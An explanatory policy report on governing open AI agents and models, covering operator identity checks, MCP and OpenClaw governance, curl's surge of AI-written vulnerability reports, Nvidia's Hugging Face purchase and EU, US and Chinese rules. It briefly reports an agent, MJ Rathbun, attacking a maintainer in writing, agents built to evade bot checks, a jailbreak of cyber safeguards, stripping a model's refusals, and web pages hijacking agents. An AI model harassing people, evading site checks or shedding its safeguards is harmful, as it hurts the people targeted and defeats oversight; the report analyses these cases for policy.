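Companies that rent out servers or run models could be required to verify their customers' identities, keep basic records and cut off an agent after a serious complaint. This works without the operator's cooperation, because the company controls a server or model the agent needs. It might well have worked on MJ Rathbun, which depended on a rented server and several model providers. Any of these companies with a verified name on file could have identified the operator to a court.

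An operator can avoid these checks by using her own hardware, a provider in a country that doesn't require them, or a stolen identity. Running the largest open models at home is expensive, so the checks would cover the most capable agents more often than weaker ones, but a weaker model can also write 1,100 insulting words. The checks also reduce the privacy that leads honest people to run open agents, since the host would have to keep records it might otherwise never collect.

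### Duties on websites

A website can set conditions for access whatever software connects to it. GitHub could require every automated account to name a verified owner, and suspend those that don't. According to Shambaugh, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, requires only an unverified X account.

The weakness is that an uncooperative operator will register her agent as a human. Websites try to catch such agents with puzzles and checks for unnatural behaviour, but some agents are built to pass them. The developer of Browser Use, one of the open agents in the Index, advertises that the agent gets around such defences and browses "like a human". MJ Rathbun's 59 hours of activity without a break for sleep would have been easy to spot, though an operator could avoid this by programming breaks.

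To close this gap, a website would have to verify people as well as agents. That could work even against an operator who controls everything on her own side, unless she borrows or buys someone else's verified account. But it would end anonymous contribution for everyone, including volunteers with good reasons to hide their names, and it would cover only the sites that adopt it. An agent shut out of GitHub could publish the same attack on its own website. The next place to look for its owner would then be the company that rents out the web address or the server.

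## Who looks after the shared software that agents depend on?

Competing agents rely on much of the same software. Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents can reach a mailbox through the same MCP server, and either may fetch a web page with curl, a free program that moves data over the internet. Operators who run a model themselves probably downloaded it from Hugging Face. The people who maintain this software range from salaried engineers at the largest AI companies to volunteers working in their spare time. Who they are and who pays them affect how fast flaws get fixed and whether one company can change the terms for everyone else.

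### From Anthropic to a foundation

Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024. On 9 December 2025 it donated the standard to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open source projects, and announced that the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) would host it. *MCP in 2026*, a history of the protocol on a personal blog, describes the AAIF as a directed fund, which means that members' payments are reserved for this work. The founding members were Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft. The AAIF also hosts Block's framework Goose and AGENTS.md, a format for giving coding agents instructions about a project.

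Those eight companies are the Platinum members, the highest tier. Each has one seat on a Technical Committee that sets the requirements for new projects and reviews their applications, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Anthropic's representative chairs the committee and Microsoft's is co-chair. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) named David Nalley of AWS chair of its governing board in February. The treasurer, April Kyle Nassi, works at Google.

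The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced that its membership had grown from 146 organisations in February to 305 in October. The newer members include JPMorgan Chase, Huawei and the Gates Foundation, and Consumer Reports and the U.S. Army joined as associates in the spring. None of them has a seat of its own on the Technical Committee, so the broad membership is a poor guide to who makes the decisions.

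### How a change to the standard is decided

Anyone can propose a change to the protocol by posting a Specification Enhancement Proposal on GitHub, under a process that Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced before the handover. A maintainer has to sponsor the proposal before the Core Maintainers, who meet every two weeks, discuss it and vote. The board and the Technical Committee do not write the protocol.

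Above them are the Lead Maintainers, who can veto decisions and appoint and remove Core Maintainers. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project, only the founders and their successors can hold this role. The founders, Justin Spahr-Summers and David Soria Parra, created MCP at Anthropic. In April, Model Context Protocol (2026) announced the promotion of Den Delimarsky, an Anthropic employee, to Lead Maintainer.

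Maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) hold their seats as individuals, not as company representatives. The project says this is partly to prevent capture by any single organisation and partly to maintain continuity when people change jobs. The rule stops a company from replacing a maintainer who votes against it, but the company still pays that person's salary. One Core Maintainer, Nick Cooper, is also OpenAI's technical lead for protocols and a member of the Agentic AI Foundation's governing board, according to the foundation's *Governing Board*.

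Amending the rules themselves requires a comment period of at least five days, a recorded vote of the Core Maintainers and the approval of LF Projects, a Linux Foundation company (Model Context Protocol). The approval requirement gives an outside body a say that it didn't have while Anthropic owned the project.

The handover therefore limits Anthropic's ownership more than its influence. Anthropic can no longer close the standard or start charging for it, but people from Anthropic can still block a change. The remaining protection is the right to fork, which means copying the standard and developing the copy separately. Forking a standard is harder than forking a program, because a new version of MCP is useful only if frameworks and servers adopt it too. Google and Microsoft could probably get a fork adopted, but a volunteer probably couldn't.

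The MCP revision of 28 July 2026 shows how the needs of companies running large services can shape the standard. Under earlier versions, a framework and a server opened a session with a handshake, and the server had to keep track of it. The new version drops the session, so any copy of a server can answer any request. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* calls this a break with the earlier standard, particularly for services spread over many machines. Keeping track of sessions across machines is mainly a problem for companies with many customers. Someone who runs one small server gains less from the change and may still have to rewrite code to stay compatible.

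Who can fix a security flaw depends on where it is. If the wording of the standard creates a weakness, the maintainers can change the text, but every framework and server then has to adopt the new version. If the mistake is in one company's server, only that company can repair it, and the AAIF can't install the repair for anyone. Core and Lead Maintainers have to send their own changes through the same process as outside contributors. This lets others check their work, but an open review of a security fix can reveal the flaw before users have the repair.

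### OpenClaw's route to a foundation

Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw alone. On 14 February 2026, about three months after releasing it, he announced that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation. According to *OpenClaw創設者がOpenAIに参加、次世代AIエージェント開発へ* (Raymond, 2026), he had considered building a large company around OpenClaw, but after 13 years of running a company he didn't want to do that again.

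In a post quoted in Outlook Business' *Peter Steinberger*, Steinberger wrote that OpenAI already sponsored OpenClaw and had promised to let him spend time on it. He said the project would stay independent and aim to support more models and companies. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026), a summary of an interview in The New Stack, reports that by November there was an OpenClaw Foundation with Vincent Koc, an early core maintainer, as chief architect.

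Several large competitors share power over MCP, and each has a reason to watch the others. OpenClaw depends more on a single sponsor, OpenAI, which sells its own models and agents. OpenAI would gain if OpenClaw worked best with its models, although nothing suggests that Steinberger or the foundation has favoured them. Users can leave OpenClaw more easily than MCP, because an operator can switch to a fork of an agent framework without anyone else's agreement. Developers have already made several variants of OpenClaw.

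A sponsor is also a practical benefit for a project that had 470 security advisories in its first months. Volunteers with other jobs may not have time to read the reports and write the fixes.

### The flood of reports at curl

The best record of what AI has done to maintainers comes from curl. Daniel Stenberg founded the project almost thirty years ago and estimates that it has about thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and servers. No company or umbrella organisation owns or oversees curl. Stenberg writes in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that this gives the project freedom but leaves it short of resources. Support contracts pay for some of the developers, including Stenberg, while others on the security team work on security reports in their free time.

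From 2019 curl paid a bounty for each confirmed vulnerability. By early 2026 many people were submitting AI-written reports they had not checked. Some described functions that didn't exist and crashes that had never happened. In January the team received seven reports within sixteen hours. Some identified ordinary bugs, but none identified a vulnerability, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* (2026). Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, ended the bounty on 31 January to remove the reward for careless reports.

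The false reports then almost disappeared, but the total number of reports kept rising. The table combines figures from Stenberg's posts, ITPro and *Nödrop*, an April article in the Swedish trade paper Elektroniktidningen.

| Period | Vulnerability reports to curl | Quality | Maintainers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | One every 50 hours | Many false reports written with AI | Bounty still open |
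| January 2026 | 20 by late in the month | No vulnerability in the batch of seven | Ended the bounty |
| April 2026 | One a day | 15–16% vulnerabilities, 30% other bugs | Dealt with them, often at weekends |
| July 2026 | Refused for the month | | Took a break from reports |
| October 2026 | About ten a day at the peak | Mostly accurate, often minor | Moved minor reports into the open |

Ending the bounty may have discouraged some careless reporters, but Stenberg thinks the improvement in quality is mainly due to better AI tools. He points out in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* that many other projects saw the same improvement, including many that don't use the platform that ran curl's bounty. Maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js agreed with him. By October his list of overloaded projects had 28 entries, including the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python and git (Stenberg (2026), in *High volume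 AI vulnerability reports*).

An accurate report can take longer to handle than a false one. Someone has to reproduce the problem, decide whether an attacker could use it, find out when it entered the code, write a fix and publish an explanation. Stenberg estimates that this takes hours to days per report. At only four hours each, one day's ten reports would fill a 40-hour working week for one person.

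Finding possible flaws costs far less than reviewing them. Stenberg's slides quote an estimate from Contrast Security, which sells security software, in which an AI scan of a program with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would cost about $128,000, roughly 400 times as much as the scan. The example suits the company's business, but the imbalance doesn't depend on the exact figures, since even at one minute each the review would cost over $4,000.

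### What the maintainers changed

In July curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. They caught up on features and documentation, and some took holidays. The CVE programme, which keeps the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, had told them that its rules require a reply to some critical reports within 72 hours, but no such case came up. Paying customers kept their support, but no company bought a new contract to get it, which Stenberg took as a sign that commercial users weren't worried (*All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026)).

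The break seems to have done no harm, but one quiet month can't show that such breaks are safe. Within weeks of the maintainers' return, somebody reported a flaw serious enough for them to bring forward the next release, version 8.23.0, which had been planned for 14 October. The release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, and the reported flaw was the first since 2023 that the project had rated high severity. If the report had arrived at the start of July, it might have waited a month.

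Since 26 October the curl project has asked people to report vulnerabilities of low or medium severity in public. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg hopes that outsiders will help to assess the reports and check the fixes. Researchers already feed curl's published fixes to AI models to look for similar mistakes, and he would rather they did this before a release than after it. He admits that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws. More than 90% of recent submissions were below high severity, so most of the work will now happen in public.

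Secrecy may also offer less protection than it used to. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the load balancer HAProxy, told Stenberg that his project was phasing out embargoes, the periods in which developers keep a flaw secret while they fix it. Different people now report the same flaw days apart, so hiding the first report achieves little. This supports Lang's argument for treating flaws found by AI as already public. The argument is weaker for serious flaws that take unusual skill or an expensive model to find, and curl still handles those privately.

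Machine-written code has brought a similar problem. Stenberg saw a steep rise in AI-assisted contributions in the autumn, and some contributors seemed not to understand the changes their agents had made. The project now allows each contributor two open code changes at a time, whether or not they use AI (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*). Other projects set rules about AI itself. Matplotlib requires that a human understand each change, so it rejected MJ Rathbun's contribution. In 2024 the Linux distribution Gentoo banned all AI-generated contributions. A cap on open changes is easier to enforce than a ban on AI, because reviewers can't reliably tell who or what wrote a change.

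In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg writes that curl has received hundreds of vulnerability reports within a few months, all involving AI to some extent, and that many describe real faults. He is replying to critics of AI who want maintainers to ignore anything made with it. Ignoring these reports would leave users exposed to anyone else who found the same faults.

### What help from the laboratories bought

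AI laboratories have offered maintainers access to their strongest models. As part of Project Glasswing, Anthropic let the Linux Foundation's Alpha-Omega project arrange access to Claude Mythos Preview for open source developers. Stenberg, who maintains curl, signed a contract and waited for weeks but never got access. Someone with access scanned curl for him instead and sent him a report in May.

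Mythos's report on curl listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in 178,000 lines of code. After several hours, curl's security team agreed with one, which was of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three described behaviour that the documentation already explained. The report also listed about twenty other bugs, nearly all of them real. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mainly marketing. But three other AI tools had searched curl before Mythos, leading to 200 to 300 fixes in under a year. Those tools had easier bugs to find, so his comparison doesn't rule out that Mythos is better.

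A larger test came through Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that checks important open source projects. On 5 November it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

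The wrong finding had the problem backwards. Its proposed repair would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

The 11% confirmation rate here and the 94% that Anthropic reports for its open source scans probably measure different things. Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) pointed to something worth fixing. The scanner was good at finding mistakes but poor at judging whether they endangered anyone. The maintainers had also recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which lowered their confirmation rate. At April's rate of 15–16%, they would have confirmed about seven of the 45.

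Some reports included patches that were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to read a long report and write the fix. Two weeks later, 11 of the bugs were still open, and the team hadn't yet looked at 23 others that the scanner had classed as ordinary. Stenberg says the project may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

This help made curl better but did little about its shortage of people. Stenberg wants companies that use curl to give the project money to pay more developers, whereas a free scan gives the existing team more work. OpenAI pays for a maintainer's time on OpenClaw, and Anthropic and OpenAI pay staff to work on MCP, which is closer to what he wants. But those projects directly help the laboratories sell agents, while curl is so common and reliable that few companies notice they depend on it. Stenberg half-jokes that he envies projects whose disastrous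 bugs brought them attention and funding.

### Nvidia and the main hub for models

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that run AI models in data centres, confirmed that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion would go to investors and up to $1 billion to employees who stay (Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest*). At the time, more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies used the hub, which held three million models and at least 500,000 datasets (UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia’s $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*).

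Many programs download weights from Hugging Face by name when an operator first sets them up. If a model disappeared from the hub, new installations would fail until someone gave the program another address. Nvidia's competitors depend on the hub too. They use it to test models on their chips and to distribute versions that run well on those chips, and they may be less willing to do so once Nvidia owns the hub, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026).

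Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the hub would carry open models from every developer and support other companies' chips and clouds, and that nobody would need Nvidia hardware to use it. Critics quoted by The Indian Express said Nvidia could keep those promises and still make models on the hub run fastest on its own chips. Developers might then choose Nvidia's hardware even though no rule required it.

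Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, once had similar worries. Lilly (2026) recalls in *It's Official* that Delangue turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025 and has called concentration of power "the biggest risk in AI". A minority investment would have given Nvidia much less control than a purchase does, though the sale doesn't prove that he was wrong then or has changed his mind.

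Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027. In late October Reuters reported that the US Department of Justice had asked whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" (NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*). Officials also asked how Nvidia could use the hub to harm rivals, according to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*. The questions are part of a wider investigation that began under President Biden and may lead to no action.

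The investigation also covers Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open source software helps run supercomputers. Nvidia promised to keep that software open too. How Nvidia treats SchedMD users who run competing chips would be better evidence than Huang's assurances of what to expect at Hugging Face, though a year is a short time to judge. Regulators could also make the promises binding as a condition of the sale.

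Having one main hub has some safety advantages. When somebody uploads a malicious file or a model made for abuse, one company can remove it from the place where most people would find it. But the same company can also remove a competitor's model, and a break-in there can affect far more people than one at a small site. OpenAI's agents showed in July that such a break-in was possible.

Developers can publish weights elsewhere, such as on their own websites, Alibaba's ModelScope or Google's Kaggle, though Alibaba and Google also have their own models to promote. An operator can protect herself more simply by keeping a copy of the model she uses. Even GLM-5.3, when compressed, fits on an ordinary hard disk.

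Replacing the whole hub would be much harder. Much of Hugging Face's software is open source, so anyone can fork it, but a fork wouldn't come with the hub's three million models, the storage and bandwidth to serve them, or its 18 million users.

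## How do governments regulate open models and open agent software?

A government can order the provider of a closed model to change it, limit who may use it or switch it off. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can do this to every copy. Rules for open models therefore have to apply to the developer before release, or to the companies that sell, host or use the model afterwards. The European Union has the most detailed rules. The United States has relied mainly on export controls, and China proposed its own in October 2026. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

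| | Published weights | Agent frameworks | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Less paperwork, but full safety duties for the most powerful models | Security duties for companies that sell them, few or none for volunteers | Duties for organisations, depending on the use |
| United States (federal) | No general limit on publishing or downloading | No special rules | No special rules |
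| China | Draft licensing for the largest and best models, with registration already in force | Draft limits on agents for defence and critical infrastructure | Official security warnings |

### What the EU's AI Act exempts

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for the systems built with them. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold for the model rules at 10^23 floating-point operations (basic calculations) in training, according to PPC Land (2026). Providers of such models must normally write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

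A free and open release exempts the developer from the two documentation duties but not the other two. To qualify, the developer has to publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. Unlike OSI's definition of open source AI, the exemption doesn't require training code.

The licence can still disqualify a model. The Commission's guidelines rule out terms that forbid commercial use or require a separate licence once a product has many users. Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably fail because large businesses need a separate agreement with Moonshot. GLM-5.3 might also fail because of Z.ai's security review for very large companies. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash is much more likely to qualify because it uses the plain MIT licence.

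The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold because of its abilities or reach. The provider must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the Chinese models with the most training computation used about 2 × 10^25 operations. This is about twice the EU's threshold, so any of them released with open weights would face the full duties.

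A voluntary code of practice explains how providers can comply with the Act. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the code acknowledges that developers can't easily monitor open weights for misuse and encourages them to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that use the model.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce the model rules. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules also apply to foreign developers who put a model on the EU market, even as a free download. A fine is a serious threat to Mistral, which is based in France, but a weaker one to a Chinese company with little European business.

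A developer can try to avoid the EU AI Act by excluding the EU in its model's licence. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that then builds the model into a product for the EU market counts as the model's provider. A small travel firm could take on duties meant for an AI laboratory, even though it didn't train the model.

The Act has no separate category for agents, so an agent counts as an AI system. Free and open systems are exempt unless they are high-risk, do something the Act prohibits or fall under its transparency rules. The transparency rules began to apply on 2 August 2026 and include a duty to design systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. An open agent that argues with strangers, as MJ Rathbun did, could therefore lose the exemption. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, though most duties for high-risk systems have yet to take effect. Someone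 who runs an agent for purely private purposes has no duties under the Act as its operator.

### Security duties for agent software

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is more relevant than the AI Act to the flaws found in OpenClaw, because it covers the security of software and connected devices. Its main duties apply to manufacturers, which include companies that sell software built on open code. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours. It must also send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

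Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to sell products without known exploitable flaws, choose secure default settings and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. If they find a flaw in an open component, they must tell its maintainers and share any fix they have written. This could help projects like curl, which receive many more reports than patches, though it doesn't require companies to pay maintainers.

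The Act does not cover volunteers who publish code outside a commercial activity. It has a category with lighter duties, the open source software steward, for organisations that give lasting support to free software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a written security policy and cooperate with the authorities. It must also report exploited flaws to the extent that it is involved in development. Authorities can't fine it for breaking these rules. The article on stewards also takes effect in December 2027. The Linux Foundation, which hosts MCP and Goose, seems to qualify as a steward, and the OpenClaw Foundation may too.

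### A volunteer, a seller and a firm that fine-tunes

Suppose a volunteer in Lyon writes an agent framework and posts it on GitHub for free. The Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to her, and the AI Act exempts her program unless its purpose falls under one of the exceptions. If criminals find a flaw that lets a web page take over the agent, she has no legal duty to report or fix it.

A company in Munich then packages the framework and sells it with support to travel agencies. It counts as the manufacturer, although it wrote little of the code. When it learns that criminals are using the flaw, it has 24 hours to warn the authorities. Because it charges for the product, it also loses the AI Act's exemption and must follow the transparency rules as the provider of an AI system. Under the new product liability rules, it may also be liable for damage caused by defects.

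A third firm, in Milan, downloads GLM-5.3 and trains it further to answer customers' emails. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a model provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computation that went into the original. If the company can't find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other models.

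Anthropic's removal of GLM-5.3's refusals, which took about 2,200 GPU hours, shows how high this threshold is. If each chip performed 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak for an Nvidia H100, the total would be

2,200 × 3,600 × 10^15 ≈ 7.9 × 10^21 operations.

The higher fallback threshold is about 420 times this amount, and the lower one is about four times. The Milan firm can therefore adapt its model without becoming a model provider, which is sensible for a business that answers emails. But someone who removes a model's refusals and uploads the result can also stay below the threshold, because the guidelines measure computation, which is a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is.

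### American policy before June 2026

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them yet. It found too little evidence to justify limits or to rule them out for good. It recommended that the government collect evidence, judge it against agreed warning signs and act if the risks grew.

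In January 2025, President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, which had commissioned the NTIA report. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models, partly because start-ups could use them without depending on a closed provider, and let developers decide whether to publish their models. Neither the report nor the plan put any duty on developers. PPC Land reports that Trump signed an order in June 2026 reviving a safety review of models before release. Tech Policy Press argues that open-weight models should not be exempt from duties to reduce risk, but considers banning them a terrible idea.

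### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government's strongest action against any AI model so far applied to two closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to them. According to Lawfare, BIS cited a possible jailbreak of the models' cyber safeguards. Lawfare also says this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to a model rather than to chips.

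According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, BIS used an "is informed" notice, a private letter telling one company that a particular export needs a licence. Such a notice takes effect without a published rule. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone. A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with added safeguards. Mythos was still available only to approved American institutions later in July, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

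The legal basis for restricting remote access to models is uncertain. Exporting weights sends the model itself abroad, but a remote user who types a prompt receives only a reply. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity is not an export, because the customer receives no commodity, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that guidance in connection with rented chips. A similar argument could apply to rented models, though a reply might contain controlled technical information.

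The order worked quickly because Anthropic controlled access to both models. The next day Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights, which a similar order could not have withdrawn. Export law therefore gives the government the most control over the models that already have the most safeguards, and using it can encourage customers to choose open-weight models, which nobody can shut off.

### What became of the proposals against Chinese weights

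According to PPC Land, Axios reported in July 2026 on several attempts within the Trump administration to restrict Chinese open models. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding more Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, which limits exports to named organisations. Two security offices considered issuing a warning about Chinese laboratories, and Commerce circulated draft rules on supply chains. The White House considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared harm to innovation stopped all of these efforts.

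On 24 July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, the administration had not listed any by 15 October over distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. Zhou describes a narrower response, including procurement bans and support for American open models. The next large federal measure, in November, restricted computing power but left Americans free to download Chinese weights.

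The Entity List mainly restricts what others may send to a listed company, such as chips, so it is poorly suited to stopping people from using what the company publishes. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, yet Revolut runs Z.ai's weights on a service in the United States, and Amazon's cloud offers Z.ai's models. PPC Land says that listing the laboratories would effectively cut off American access to them without a licence, but Z.ai's case suggests that it would do less.

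A ban on Chinese models would have to define which models count as Chinese. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks what would happen to a copy on an American company's own servers, a model that an American start-up had improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. Derivatives of Chinese models are common. Alibaba's Qwen is the base of roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to National Law Review, and national AI projects in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have built on it. A ban could keep law-abiding American companies from using these models, but it would do little to stop a criminal who already has the files.

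American law might also protect publishing. In 2000, in a case about export controls on encryption programs, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Weights are harder to classify because people can't read ideas in them as they can in code. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers the legal status of weights unclear but argues that any licensing system should include free speech protections anyway.

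### Where export controls can still work

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work once weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints. The files are a poor chokepoint because American export rules generally exempt published software, and a licence requirement can't stop someone in Jakarta from copying a file from a server in Paris. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled the export of weights only for closed models, as Just Security points out. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

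Computing power is a better point of control, because a developer needs it before there are any weights to publish. Export conditions on chips can also cover the weights trained on them. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department agreed to consider case by case whether chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 could be exported to China. One condition was that cloud companies receiving the chips promise not to transfer weights trained on them, according to National Law Review.

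Chinese developers could also rent advanced chips in other countries instead of importing them. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send covered chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give a company headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. Chips already installed abroad can also need authorisation if their owner starts renting them out in this way. Suppliers must check that data centres know who owns their customers. The rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

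The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. This equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip averages 40% of 10^15 operations a second, 750 chips perform 3 × 10^17 operations a second. Training a model as large as China's biggest so far would take

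2 × 10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 6.7 × 10^7 seconds,

or a little over two years. No company could keep up with its rivals at that pace. It might rent chips below the limit from several unrelated data centres, but training one model across them would be slow and difficult, and the rule adds together data centres that share a workload.

The limit can delay the next strong open model, but it does little to stop people from running or altering models that are already public. GLM-5.3's compressed weights take up about 750 gigabytes, which would fit on ten chips with 80 gigabytes each, although a working system needs some extra memory. Removing the model's refusals took 2,200 GPU hours, which 750 chips could complete in about three hours.

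It is too early to measure how much the rule will delay model releases. In late November, unnamed sources told Reuters that it could push Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, from that month to the first quarter of 2027 or later (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). The rule was only days old, so it is unlikely to have caused the model's existing delay, which one source blamed partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation. Moonshot is more exposed to the rule because it rents its computing power and prefers foreign providers. If it loses access to them completely, it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve.

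Chinese developers may not lose all access to overseas computing. Some operators that already provide such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and BIS will decide each request separately, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Chinese developers are also working with Huawei on domestic chips. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that 2027 will be critical in showing whether those chips can sustain long training runs.

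The rule may also face a challenge in court. WilmerHale notes that BIS had earlier supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests BIS thought existing law might not be enough. BIS (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from using remote access to evade existing limits on chips. If the rule survives, it could slow all of a developer's large models, including those with no unusual cyber or biological risk. This could lengthen the capability lag and give defenders more time to install patches.

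### State laws

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and report on their tests when they release a model. All developers covered by the law must tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law counts letting others copy or modify a model as deploying it, so developers who publish weights have the same duties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach and doesn't exempt open-weight models either.

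The effect in practice is less even. According to ChinaTalk, no Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 was estimated to have reached California's threshold of 10^26 operations. The strongest open models are Chinese, so they fall below that threshold even where they exceed the EU's. A law that relied on cyber tests instead could cover GLM-5.3 regardless of its training computation, but California would then have to enforce it against a company in Beijing.

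### China's draft export controls

China's government has encouraged open release. President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries should seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), though he also warned about how AI was advancing. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues say these rules deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and much less with tests for dangerous abilities.

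On 16 October 2026 China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted. ChinaTalk explains that developers would need a licence to export the weights or private core technology of a model that was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten. The ranking could be for overall performance, usage, safety or another measure, and the draft doesn't say whose rankings count.

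News reports differ on how many models China's draft export controls would cover. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) says the draft restricts models that were trained on "important data" and also meet a size or ranking test. "Important data" means information whose leak could harm national security, the economy or the public. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* says either condition would be enough. If both are necessary, the controls might not cover a very large model trained only on ordinary text and code.

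China's draft export controls treat open source more favourably than other exports. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and new exports for open source development could get automatic licences. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* says these licences would let exports proceed once registered. Deploying a covered model abroad would count as an export, but offering it to foreign customers through an API would not.

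ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for public technology gives developers a reason to release large models before the rules become final, because the rules would not cover those models afterwards. The public comment period ended on 15 November. A temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies has applied since the announcement, according to National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). ChinaTalk thinks the registration form's question about exports without a contract may be aimed partly at open releases.

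The strictest part of China's proposal would ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). The commerce ministry said such technology could threaten China and others if criminals or other non-state groups obtained it. Chinese companies' decisions since October suggest that the proposed ban already influences them. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November even though the model has more than two trillion parameters, but it had also reduced the model's attack abilities.

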